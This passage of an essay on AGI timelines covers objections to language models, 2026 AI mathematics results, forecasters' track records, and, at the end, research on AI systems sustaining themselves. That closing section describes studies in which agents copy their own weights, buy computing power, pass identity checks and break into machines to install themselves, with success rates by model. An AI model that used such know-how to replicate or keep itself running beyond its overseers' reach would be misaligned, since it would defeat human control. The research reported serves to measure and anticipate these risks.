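Part of this weakness comes from the software around the model, which developers can improve without waiting for a new model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes running GPT-5.6 Sol with its earlier reasoning retained and compaction switched on. The model completed all six levels of one game in which no frontier model had got past the first level in the official set-up.

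A job lasts much longer than a game. PYMNTS reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, can read about 1,500 pages at once. If an employee's emails, meetings and documents came to 50 pages a day, they would reach that limit in six weeks of work. The agent would then have to condense the record or search it, and it might discard a detail that mattered a year later. Fine-tuning could put some of this knowledge into the model's weights, but someone would have to repeat the fine-tuning as the job changed.

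Karpathy's objection therefore still applies to jobs that depend on months of accumulated knowledge. Better memory has weakened the objection for projects that last hours or days, which include much of programming and research.

### Whether language models are the wrong design

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks no amount of practice will turn language models into AGI. In September 2026 he still called them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*.

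One of his arguments is mathematical. A language model writes one token at a time. If each token has a chance *e* of taking the answer irreversibly off course, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays on course is:

P = (1 − e)^n

Reasoning models can notice a bad step and go back, and agents can run their code and see it fail. If every error were irreversible, models could never do long tasks reliably. With an error rate of one in a thousand tokens, an answer of 1,000 tokens would have a 37% chance of staying on course, and one of 10,000 tokens would have a chance of about one in 22,000. The growth of time horizons from minutes to hours is good evidence that models do recover from many of their mistakes.

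LeCun also argues that intelligence requires a world model, an internal representation of how the world will respond to an action, and that predicting text is a poor way to acquire one. ARC-AGI-3 provides some direct evidence on this, because ARC Prize observed Astra turning unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and inventing its own shorthand to keep track of them. These rules amount to a world model in a useful sense, though the behaviour of a crowded kitchen cannot be written in a few lines as a game's rules can. LeCun's argument is therefore stronger against AI doing physical work than against AI doing desk work.

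Many researchers shared his doubts in early 2025. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

The survey asked about current approaches when reasoning models were only months old. Developers have since added much more reinforcement learning and better memory, so AGI could arrive soon without proving the 76% wrong. The respondents also answered before nearly all the results in this section, so the survey shows what experts thought in early 2025 and is poor evidence about the limits of today's models.

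### Mathematics in 2026

Research mathematics is a harder test of originality than any game, because nobody knows the answer beforehand. A year ago, the evidence favoured those who doubted that AI could pass it. In November 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025) reports that the model had only found overlooked solutions on the internet. Another company's model did prove an Erdős conjecture, but only the easier of two versions. The mathematician who runs the website that collects these problems compared its difficulty to that of a competition question.

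On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Riemann conjectured in 1859 that, apart from a simple known set, all the inputs for which the zeta function equals zero lie on one vertical line. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that the positions of these zeros determine how far the count of prime numbers strays from its estimated value.

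Alpöge published a short note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from the basic axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that the kernel has several versions in different programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

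Outsiders have verified this proof. The day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it after checking four things:

- The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It comes from Mathlib, a shared library of Lean mathematics, and experts had already vetted it.
- Alpöge's code compiles. Dozens of people had reported success.
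- The theorem in his code is exactly Mathlib's statement. Two independent tools confirmed the match.
- The steps are valid, according to several independent proof checkers.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check that also found no errors, and a successful check of a rewritten proof with only about 76,000 lines.

Understanding the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide still depends on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. On 2 December the Berkeley mathematician Olga Holtz published a six-page account of the central idea, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026). No journal had yet published a complete version for human readers, and the Clay Mathematics Institute hadn't decided whether to award its $1 million prize, according to International Business Times'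 *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* describes how Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler problem that he understood. Claude then supplied key steps, some in areas where he admits he is not an expert. The proof is therefore evidence that AI can produce important new ideas under expert direction, but it doesn't show that AI can choose and pursue a research programme by itself.

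Outside checks of the year's other large results vary:

- **Zeros of the zeta function (August).** Claude proved that more than two-thirds of the zeros lie on Riemann's line and are "simple", a technical condition. Anthropic reports that a Lean version passes the standard validation tool. The references in *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) include a different proof of the same result by Lamzouri.
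- **Navier–Stokes (September).** OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't match the written paper, although Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem (Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026)).
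- **Quasi-Riemann hypothesis (October).** OpenAI announced a proof of this weaker statement, according to Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*. For the zeta function, the certified proof of the full hypothesis now implies it.
- **Kakeya conjecture and Exponential Time Hypothesis (October).** OpenAI claimed to have proved the first and disproved the second. Hindustan Times reports that it released the output for experts to study, but gives no outside verdict.
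- **Yang–Mills theory (October).** OpenAI claimed to have proved the first half of this prize problem, that the theory is mathematically sound. Five outside physicists convened by the company confirmed that the Lean code addresses the right question, but the 1,147-page written proof remains secret (Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*).
- **A stronger Navier–Stokes result (November).** Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced this on the same day as the Riemann proof. In late November Hindustan Times reported that nobody outside their team had checked it.

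Mathematicians and others also dispute how much of the September proof originated with AI. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports Buckmaster's complaint that OpenAI's system followed the approach he and Alpöge were already taking. Others allege that OpenAI used unpublished work that mathematicians had shared with its tools. OpenAI strongly denies wrongdoing.

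Even so, the certified Riemann proof shows that language models can do more than repeat or lightly rearrange what people already know. It bears much less on Newman's objection, because proofs in Lean have the most dependable scoring program of any intellectual work. To have even a 50% chance of getting all 17 million lines right at the first attempt, Claude would have needed an error rate below one in 24 million lines. It could be far less accurate than that because Lean rejects invalid steps.

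Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* suggests that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, is more worried. He predicts in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the same methods will make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. Both could be right, because a system that plans weddings badly could still speed up the development of its successors.

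### Results outside the tests

If benchmark scores carried over fully to work, people who use AI should already be getting much more done. Studies have found smaller gains than the scores suggest, though most of the studies used older models.

A randomised trial in the summer of 2025 gave 153 novices a series of biology laboratory tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 5.2% of those with access to AI completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. With so few successes, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. The models it tested are more than a year old, and they were advising beginners on laboratory work, which is quite different from desk work.

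In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind unpublished papers written for a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both papers the agents produced. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions gave a similar result. Both models have since been superseded, and two papers are a tiny sample, but the agents failed at the part of research that is hardest to grade automatically.

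According to an MIT Sloan article of September 2026, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Their data predate GPT-6 Astra.

A bottleneck in the rest of the work could explain why releases increased less than coding did. If coding was about 36% of the original work, making it 2.8 times as fast and leaving everything else unchanged would raise releases by 30%. Design, testing and deciding what customers want would make up the rest. This explanation fits the sceptics' view of current tools, but AI that could also do those other jobs would remove the bottleneck.

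### What the objections now imply

The evidence from 2026 counts most strongly against the claims that language models can't handle new problems and that their errors must multiply until long work becomes impossible. Unreliability is still a serious problem where mistakes are harmful and hard to notice. The objections about unclear goals, judgement and long-term learning have held up best, and Hong's result suggests they still applied to the strongest public models in November.

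Those remaining weaknesses could delay AGI or prevent it, depending on how fast AI is improving at real work. Naam's estimate of a 16-minute horizon at 80% success on OpenAI's research tasks offers a rough starting point. If it describes October 2026, the horizon would reach a working month or a working year on these dates:

| Doubling time | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2029 | December 2029 |
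| 4 months | November 2029 | Early 2031 |
| 196 days | October 2031 | September 2033 |
| 8 months | December 2032 | May 2035 |

Both dates still fall within the one-to-five-year window at the four-month rate, even with this much lower starting point. If Naam is right that horizons on real work grow much more slowly, AI would not reach a horizon of one working year within that window.

The success rate of OpenAI's agents on in-house tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October, which is some reason to doubt him. If success falls with task length as gradually as it did for Claude Mythos Preview, the agents' time horizon doubled about every four months over that period. But the figures cover one company and one range of task lengths, and researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. The figures also concern AI research, where developers have the strongest reason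 to improve their models, so progress in management, teaching or law could be slower.

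## What do forecasters expect, and how well have they done?

Nobody can calculate how long AI's remaining weaknesses will delay AGI, so any date is a judgement. Forecasters' dates range from this month to the end of the century.

### The main forecasts

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AGI under its demanding definition, which covers every desk occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The panel's superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, had a median date of 2047. Fitting a lognormal curve to the experts' dates and multiplying by the 80% gives about a 5% chance of AGI by the end of 2031.

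AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed researchers published in leading AI conferences and journals since 2016. It asks them when there will be a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median answer in the latest round was 2042, and 2098 for machines that could automate every occupation. AI Impacts published these results in September 2026, but the researchers had answered in December 2024. In the 2023 round, they gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. If the probabilities in the newer forecast are spread over time in the same way, the chance by the end of 2031 is about 25%.

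Metaculus users expect AGI sooner. In early 2026 they gave it a 25% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2033, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years*. By late July, Metaculus's own list of questions showed median dates of August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for "general" AI. In January, traders on the betting site Kalshi put the chance of OpenAI achieving AGI by 2030 at 40%.

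TechBullion also collects forecasts that company leaders made in early 2026. Amodei said AGI would probably arrive within a few years, possibly by 2027. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI expected human-level performance on most professional tasks within 12 to 18 months of February 2026. Elon Musk expected AGI by the end of 2026, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 50%. The article gives the median of the 2023 researcher survey as 2040 instead of 2047, so its other figures may also be wrong.

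Most entries in *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), from the annual State of AI Report, describe checkable events, such as an agent halving its failure rate on new tasks after a month of customer work. But one entry reads only "AGI 2027." It has no definition of AGI and no probability, so almost any outcome could count as a hit or a miss.

In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

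In this table, "about" marks an estimate based on published dates:

| Forecaster, date | What has to exist | Condition | Median or stated date | Chance by end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | AI that beats strong professionals in every desk occupation | Dates assume arrival before 2100 | 2050 | About 5% |
| The same panel's superforecasters | The same | The same | 2047 | About 5%, if their uncertainty is similar |
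| AI Impacts researchers, December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | No major disruption to science | 2042 | About 25% |
| The same survey | Machines able to automate every occupation | The same | 2098 | Probably under 10% |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | None | August 2028 | Over 50% |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "General" AI | None | October 2032 | About 40% |
| Astral Codex Ten, 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | None | 2034 | About 40% |
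| Hassabis, early 2026 | AGI, undefined | None | 2030 | At least 50% |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AGI, undefined | None | Possibly 2027 | Not stated |
| Suleyman, February 2026 | Human level on most professional tasks | None | February to August 2027 | Not stated |
| Musk, January 2026 | AGI, undefined | Enough infrastructure at xAI | End of 2026 | Not stated |
| State of AI Report, October 2026 | AGI, undefined | None | 2027 | Not stated |
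| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35% to 65% before 2028 | At least 35% to 65% |

### Definitions, conditions and real disagreement

The wording of a question alone can change a forecast by decades. The two AI Impacts dates are 56 years apart, although machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to automate every occupation. AI Impacts cannot fully explain the gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, treats it as a framing effect, in which people give substantially different answers to different versions of a question. When asked about occupations, people may picture a world without surgeons or priests rather than a list of tasks.

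The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, defining AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. Those groups add up to 66% of the sample, yet 52.4% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must have held both views. The sample is too small and self-selected to represent the field, but it shows how much a looser definition can change the answer.

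Whether a forecast assumes no slowdown makes less difference. In the earlier worked example, allowing for a slowdown took only 12 percentage points off the chance of AGI by 2031. A difference of that size could explain the gap between the AI Futures Project's forecast and Metaculus's, but it could not bring the AI Futures Project's forecast down to 5%.

Real disagreement remains even when the definition and condition are the same. In the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, three authors forecast the arrival of an automated coder, all assuming no slowdown:

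| Author | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for AGI are only about two years apart, but the dates by which they give it a 90% chance of arriving are four decades apart. Kokotajlo is nearly certain that current progress will lead to AGI, while Lifland sees a substantial chance that something important is missing.

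Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, find a similar mixture in the larger panel, attributing about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. Alexander's definition is somewhat easier to meet than the panel's because it leaves out a tenth of jobs, but that explains little of the gap between 40% and 5% by 2031. Most of the gap probably comes from disagreement about how fast AI will improve and what it still lacks.

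### How recent forecasts turned out

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (October 2026) compared 18 months of AI progress with what people had predicted. He found that superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than occurred. AI experts came closer but still expected progress to be too slow, while company leaders expected it to be slightly too fast.

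| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, difficult programming problems | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
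| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had expected more progress than most on the mathematics and programming tests, so the typical forecaster missed by more. He gives two reasons for his own errors. He expected progress to slow partway back to its pre-2024 pace, and he misread low scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so a score of 4% can be much closer to 50% than it looks.

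Forecasters did worst on mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, researchers' median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. If a proof that Claude found under a mathematician's direction counts, AI did this about 28 years earlier, with the certified proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. The panel that Murphy and colleagues describe did better on an easier question, giving AI a 60% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve such a problem by 2040. A quarter of those experts gave it 81% and another quarter only 30%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

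Todd chose which forecasts to score, and he had argued publicly that AGI could come by 2030, so others should check his verdict. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a more mixed verdict. The median forecasts in its survey for the end of 2025 were almost exactly right on FrontierMath (40% forecast, 40.7% actual) and somewhat low on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use (60% forecast, 72.6% actual). The only bad miss was on the hacking test Cybench (62% forecast, 82% actual).

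These respondents expected higher AI scores on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 than Todd expected by the end of 2026, so only some groups of forecasters underestimated the pace of progress. People who volunteer for a survey about AI benchmarks probably follow the field unusually closely. One-year forecasts also leave less time for an error in the growth rate to build up.

AI researchers' forecasts have been more accurate in the past. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 32 milestones in AI Impacts' 2016 survey of 352 researchers and judged that, taken as a whole, the forecasts had got the pace of progress "just right" over the following six years. That makes the researchers' large error on mathematics more surprising, but it is also a reason not to dismiss their long-range dates entirely.

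### Promises that came late or not at all

People who promise AGI soon have a poor record of their own. Musk predicted it by 2025 and then by 2026. By September 2026 AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions about AI and found that four had failed:

- Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete.
- Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025.
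- Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025.

The one success was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Five predictions picked for being loud are a small and biased sample. The ledger also counts a prediction that comes true six months late the same as one that never does, which may explain why Todd judges company leaders less harshly. He estimates that what they promised in six months usually took six to 18. If longer forecasts also took one to three times as long as promised, Suleyman's forecast of 18 months from February 2026 would come true by August 2030 at the latest, still within the one-to-five-year window.

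Self-driving cars are a reason to doubt that it holds. In 2016 several large carmakers said that by 2021 they would be selling, or close to selling, cars that needed no human driver under set conditions, but they were not. The cars could handle ordinary traffic long before they could handle the many kinds of rare situations. AI agents face the same problem in jobs where mistakes have serious consequences.

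Aguirre relied on Metaculus when he wrote in March 2025 that skilled forecasters gave AGI, "by some definition", a 25% chance within one to two years and 50% within two to five. The ranges combine the site's easier and harder questions. Nothing has refuted them, since an event with a 25% chance usually doesn't happen and the five years last until 2030. But if the upper end comes from the question about "general" AI, that question's median date moved from about March 2030 to October 2032 in the following 16 months, so the expected wait grew from about five years to more than six.

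Researchers' forecasts for AGI have moved earlier. The AI Impacts median was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024, so the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, an expert survey from the early 2010s reposted in 2025, found a median of 2040 to 2050, a range that includes the latest AI Impacts median.

These surveys have their own biases. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers, and only about 10% replied. According to Portfolio, the organisers think staff at frontier companies are probably underrepresented because those companies publish less than they used to. These staff may know more than academics about upcoming models, but they also have more to gain from optimism.

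### The record of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described AI taking over coding and then AI research during 2027, which its authors intended as the most likely course of events. Their median dates were later, because unexpected delays can add much more time than unexpectedly fast progress can save.

By late 2025, the AI 2027 forecast looked too early. Marcus argued in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Kokotajlo's revised dates proved governments had built policy on a fantasy. In January 2026, Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, citing The Guardian, reported that the AI 2027 group now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. By August, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had returned to November 2027, and in November the whole group expected a superhuman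 AI researcher in 2027.

The group graded its own scenario in August and found that reality had moved 70% to 90% as fast. If that pace holds, an event that the scenario places at the end of 2027 would happen between March 2028 and early 2029, which is still inside the window. Progress on individual measures varied widely around that average. Revenue was ahead of the scenario, whose leading company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Time horizons lagged behind the scenario's curve, especially in the data on real work that Naam uses in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

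*AI 2027* has therefore been one of the more accurate forecasts of AI's overall pace, but it has not yet passed its hardest test, whether AI can take over research. The changes of mind in between show how strongly a few months of news can affect even careful forecasters. Others changed their minds just as sharply. In October 2025, for example, Karpathy called AI agents "slop", and two months later called them "alien tools" that were shaking up his profession, as 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* recounts.

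The recent shift toward short forecasts could also reverse. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting to METR's report on Anthropic. Marcus wrote in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027. By his own count, 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 were correct. But he also dismissed a July 2025 forecast by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as "pure fantasy", and Todd credits that forecast with anticipating AI's breakthroughs in mathematics.

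### Whether beating benchmark forecasts brings AGI closer

If forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve on benchmarks, their dates for AGI may also be too late. How much too late depends on whether benchmarks measure the abilities that today's AI still needs to become AGI.

Todd expected AI to take about five years, from August 2025 to 2030, to approach a perfect score on FrontierMath, and it took about one. If the Forecasting Research Institute's experts overestimated how long everything would take by a cautious factor of four, the 24 years between their survey and 2050 would shrink to six, and AGI would arrive around 2032. But if half of those 24 years were for problems that benchmarks barely measure, such as learning on the job, and the experts judged those correctly, only the other 12 years would shrink, to three. AGI would then take 15 years and arrive around 2041.

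Past forecasts give this distinction some support. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found that forecasters in an older Metaculus tournament with cash prizes had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research output and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. The analyst warned that nobody else had thoroughly checked the results. The pattern has since held only in part, because AI companies' revenue also grew faster than forecasters expected. Most forecasters did not expect large effects on GDP or employment by now, and none have appeared.

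The panel's experts barely changed their forecasts of AI's importance after nine months of unexpectedly fast progress. On a ten-point scale of a technology's impact, on which electricity scores 8 and agriculture 9, their average forecast for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Either the panellists think benchmarks are a poor guide to AI's effect on the wider world, or they have been slow to learn from their mistakes.

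Their forecasts of time horizons suggest the second explanation is at least partly right. The median expert expected AI to reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Claude Mythos Preview's result came out while the survey was open. If the horizon doubled from there at even METR's slowest rate, it would reach eight hours in December 2026. The panel's 2050 date for AGI therefore deserves less weight than its members' credentials suggest. Replacing it with 2031 would also require evidence from real work, and that evidence is much weaker.

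### Multiplying ten probabilities

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, reach a much lower number by breaking the path to AGI into steps. They estimate the chance of each step happening by 2043, given that the earlier ones succeed:

| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns new skills faster than people do | 40% |
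| Running it costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

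Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives 0.4%. The multiplication is a useful check on optimism, because someone who thinks each step is fairly likely can easily forget how unlikely it is that all of them succeed.

The probabilities of successive steps can be multiplied even if the steps depend on each other, because P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) always holds. The common objection that the steps are not independent therefore does not make the multiplication invalid. But each later number must be the probability of that step given that all the earlier ones have succeeded. People find it hard to imagine a world where that has happened, and tend to give a number closer to the one for today's world.

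A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 60%, 40% and 16% were really the separate chances of the first three steps, which multiply to 3.8%. Suppose also that there is a 15% chance that AGI is an easy problem, in which case each step has a 90% chance. The easy case contributes 0.15 × 0.9³, or 10.9%, to the chance of all three steps, and the harder case adds about 0.4%. The total is about 11%, three times the product, even though the separate chances are still 60%, 40% and 16%.

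Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipate this objection, acknowledging that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and explain how they adjusted their numbers. They assume that a world on course for AGI would build chip factories and power stations much faster, but would also face higher risks of war and regulation. Dependence between steps can therefore lower the result too. The pauses and proposed speed limits of 2026 fit their expectation that progress would provoke resistance. Readers still have to trust that the adjustments were large enough. The ten estimates have a geometric mean of 58%. Raising that mean to 75% would raise the final probability from 0.4% to 6%, and raising it to 80% would give 11%.

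The paper's cost estimate has held up worst. It assumes that the human brain does 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, and gives an 80% chance that AGI will need between a ten-thousandth and ten thousand times as much. A leading AI chip of 2023 could do about 10¹⁵, so matching the brain would take at least 100,000 of them. Today's models do many tasks that take a person hours, and no developer needs nearly that many chips to run one copy. The computing power needed for those tasks is near or below the bottom of the paper's range.

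Their target is also much harder to reach than AGI as most of the forecasts above define it. "Transformative" AGI must do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less, and companies must already have deployed it at scale. AI for desk work might not need the steps for robots and mass production, and removing them raises the estimate from 0.4% to 1.4%. Also raising the probability of the cost step from 16% to 80% gives 7%. Then raising the combined probability of the first two steps from 24% to 60% gives 18%, and assuming no deliberate delay by governments or by AI brings it to 29%.

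These replacement numbers are guesses, and the result still applies to 2043. They show that most of the gap between 0.4% and an ordinary forecast comes from what is being forecast and a few disputable estimates, not from multiplying probabilities. Someone could agree that robots and factories will not transform the economy by 2043 and still expect AI to do most desk work by 2031.

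## What would an AI system need to sustain itself, and how much of it exists?

Forecasts of AGI don't settle when an AI system could keep itself running, which takes a different set of abilities. Since 2024 researchers have tested several of them directly. Such a system has to:

- obtain computing, by renting or stealing it;
- keep a copy of its weights and install them on new machines;
- earn money, unless it steals everything it uses;
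- notice faults and repair them;
- adapt as prices, software and rules change over months.

A system needs all five of these abilities to sustain itself. If it earns well but can't restart itself, it stops at its first serious crash, and if it copies itself flawlessly but can't pay its bills, it loses its rented servers. Small weaknesses also add up. If each ability has a 95% chance of working throughout a given month, there is a 77% chance that all five do, and about a 5% chance that the system lasts a year. If each has a 99% chance, the system's chance of lasting a year rises to 55%.

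Running more copies raises the chance that at least one survives. If each copy has a 5% chance of lasting the year, ten copies give a 40% chance that at least one does, and more if the survivors replace the ones that fail. This assumes the copies fail independently, but they share the same weights and so the same blind spots.

Sustaining itself is in some ways much easier for an AI system than reaching AGI. The system only needs to do work it is good at, and most of its attempts can fail as long as enough succeed. But it is harder in other ways, because an AGI run by a company has staff to restart it and pay for its electricity. A self-sustaining system has to manage for months with nobody to correct it, which requires the long-term memory and judgement that today's agents lack most.

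### Copying onto a machine that is ready for it

The early tests covered little more than copying. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai told two open-weight models each to start a running copy of itself on the machine it was using. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B succeeded in nine of ten trials and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B in five of ten. The researchers supplied a server with eight AI chips, the model's files were already in the agent's working folder, and the machine had no defenses against copying.

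Some of the failures were elementary. One agent ended its run by shutting down its own model over a suspected conflict between two programs. Llama sometimes started a dummy program and treated it as the copy's model.

The same group then tested 32 systems, mostly on smaller models. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 copied themselves to a separate target at least once in ten trials. The success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion weights to 70% for one with 123 billion. The target had only basic software, so the agents had to work out what was missing and install it. A few also succeeded when the researchers restricted the network or left too little disk space.

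*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) points out that these agents had legitimate access to the target. A September 2025 study, summarised in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, objects that copying alone doesn't make a system dangerous, and that autonomy, persistence, objectives and access to tools matter far more. Both criticisms are fair. The Fudan experiments show that a model can install itself when someone provides the files, the hardware and the login. That was worth knowing in 2024, but "surpassed the red line" overstates it.

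RepliBench, a set of tests published in 2025, covers more of the steps involved in an AI copying itself, including passing financial services' identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations, while by summer 2025 two frontier models succeeded more than 60% of the time on those evaluations. Models did best at simplified tasks that involved obtaining computing power and money, but struggled to install themselves on new computers and keep their access to them.

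RepliBench scores each step separately, which overstates how well a system would do at completing them in sequence. Its headline figures can also overstate ability by allowing repeated attempts. Air and colleagues note that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of 20 task families when it needed only one success in ten attempts. A model with a 7% chance of success per attempt would score above 50% on that measure. Ten tries are realistic for buying a server, since a refused order does little harm, but not for steps where a mistake gets an account closed. The UK AI Security Institute itself judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would also have to avoid notice.

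### Breaking in first

Air and colleagues, at the safety group Palisade Research, tested an agent that had to break into a machine before copying a model to it. The agent received one prompt, a command line and the target's address. It had to find a weakness, take control of the machine, install a model there and get the model to answer requests. Nobody told the agent what the weakness was or helped it during the run.

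However, the targets were easy. Each had a single common weakness and stored login details where a successful break-in would reveal them. None had the firewalls, rate limits or intrusion detection that a real company might use. Every target also had suitable chips.

| Model | Working copies, all runs | Working copies, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
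| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 43 (14%) | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 40 (72%) | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 50 | 0 of 47 |
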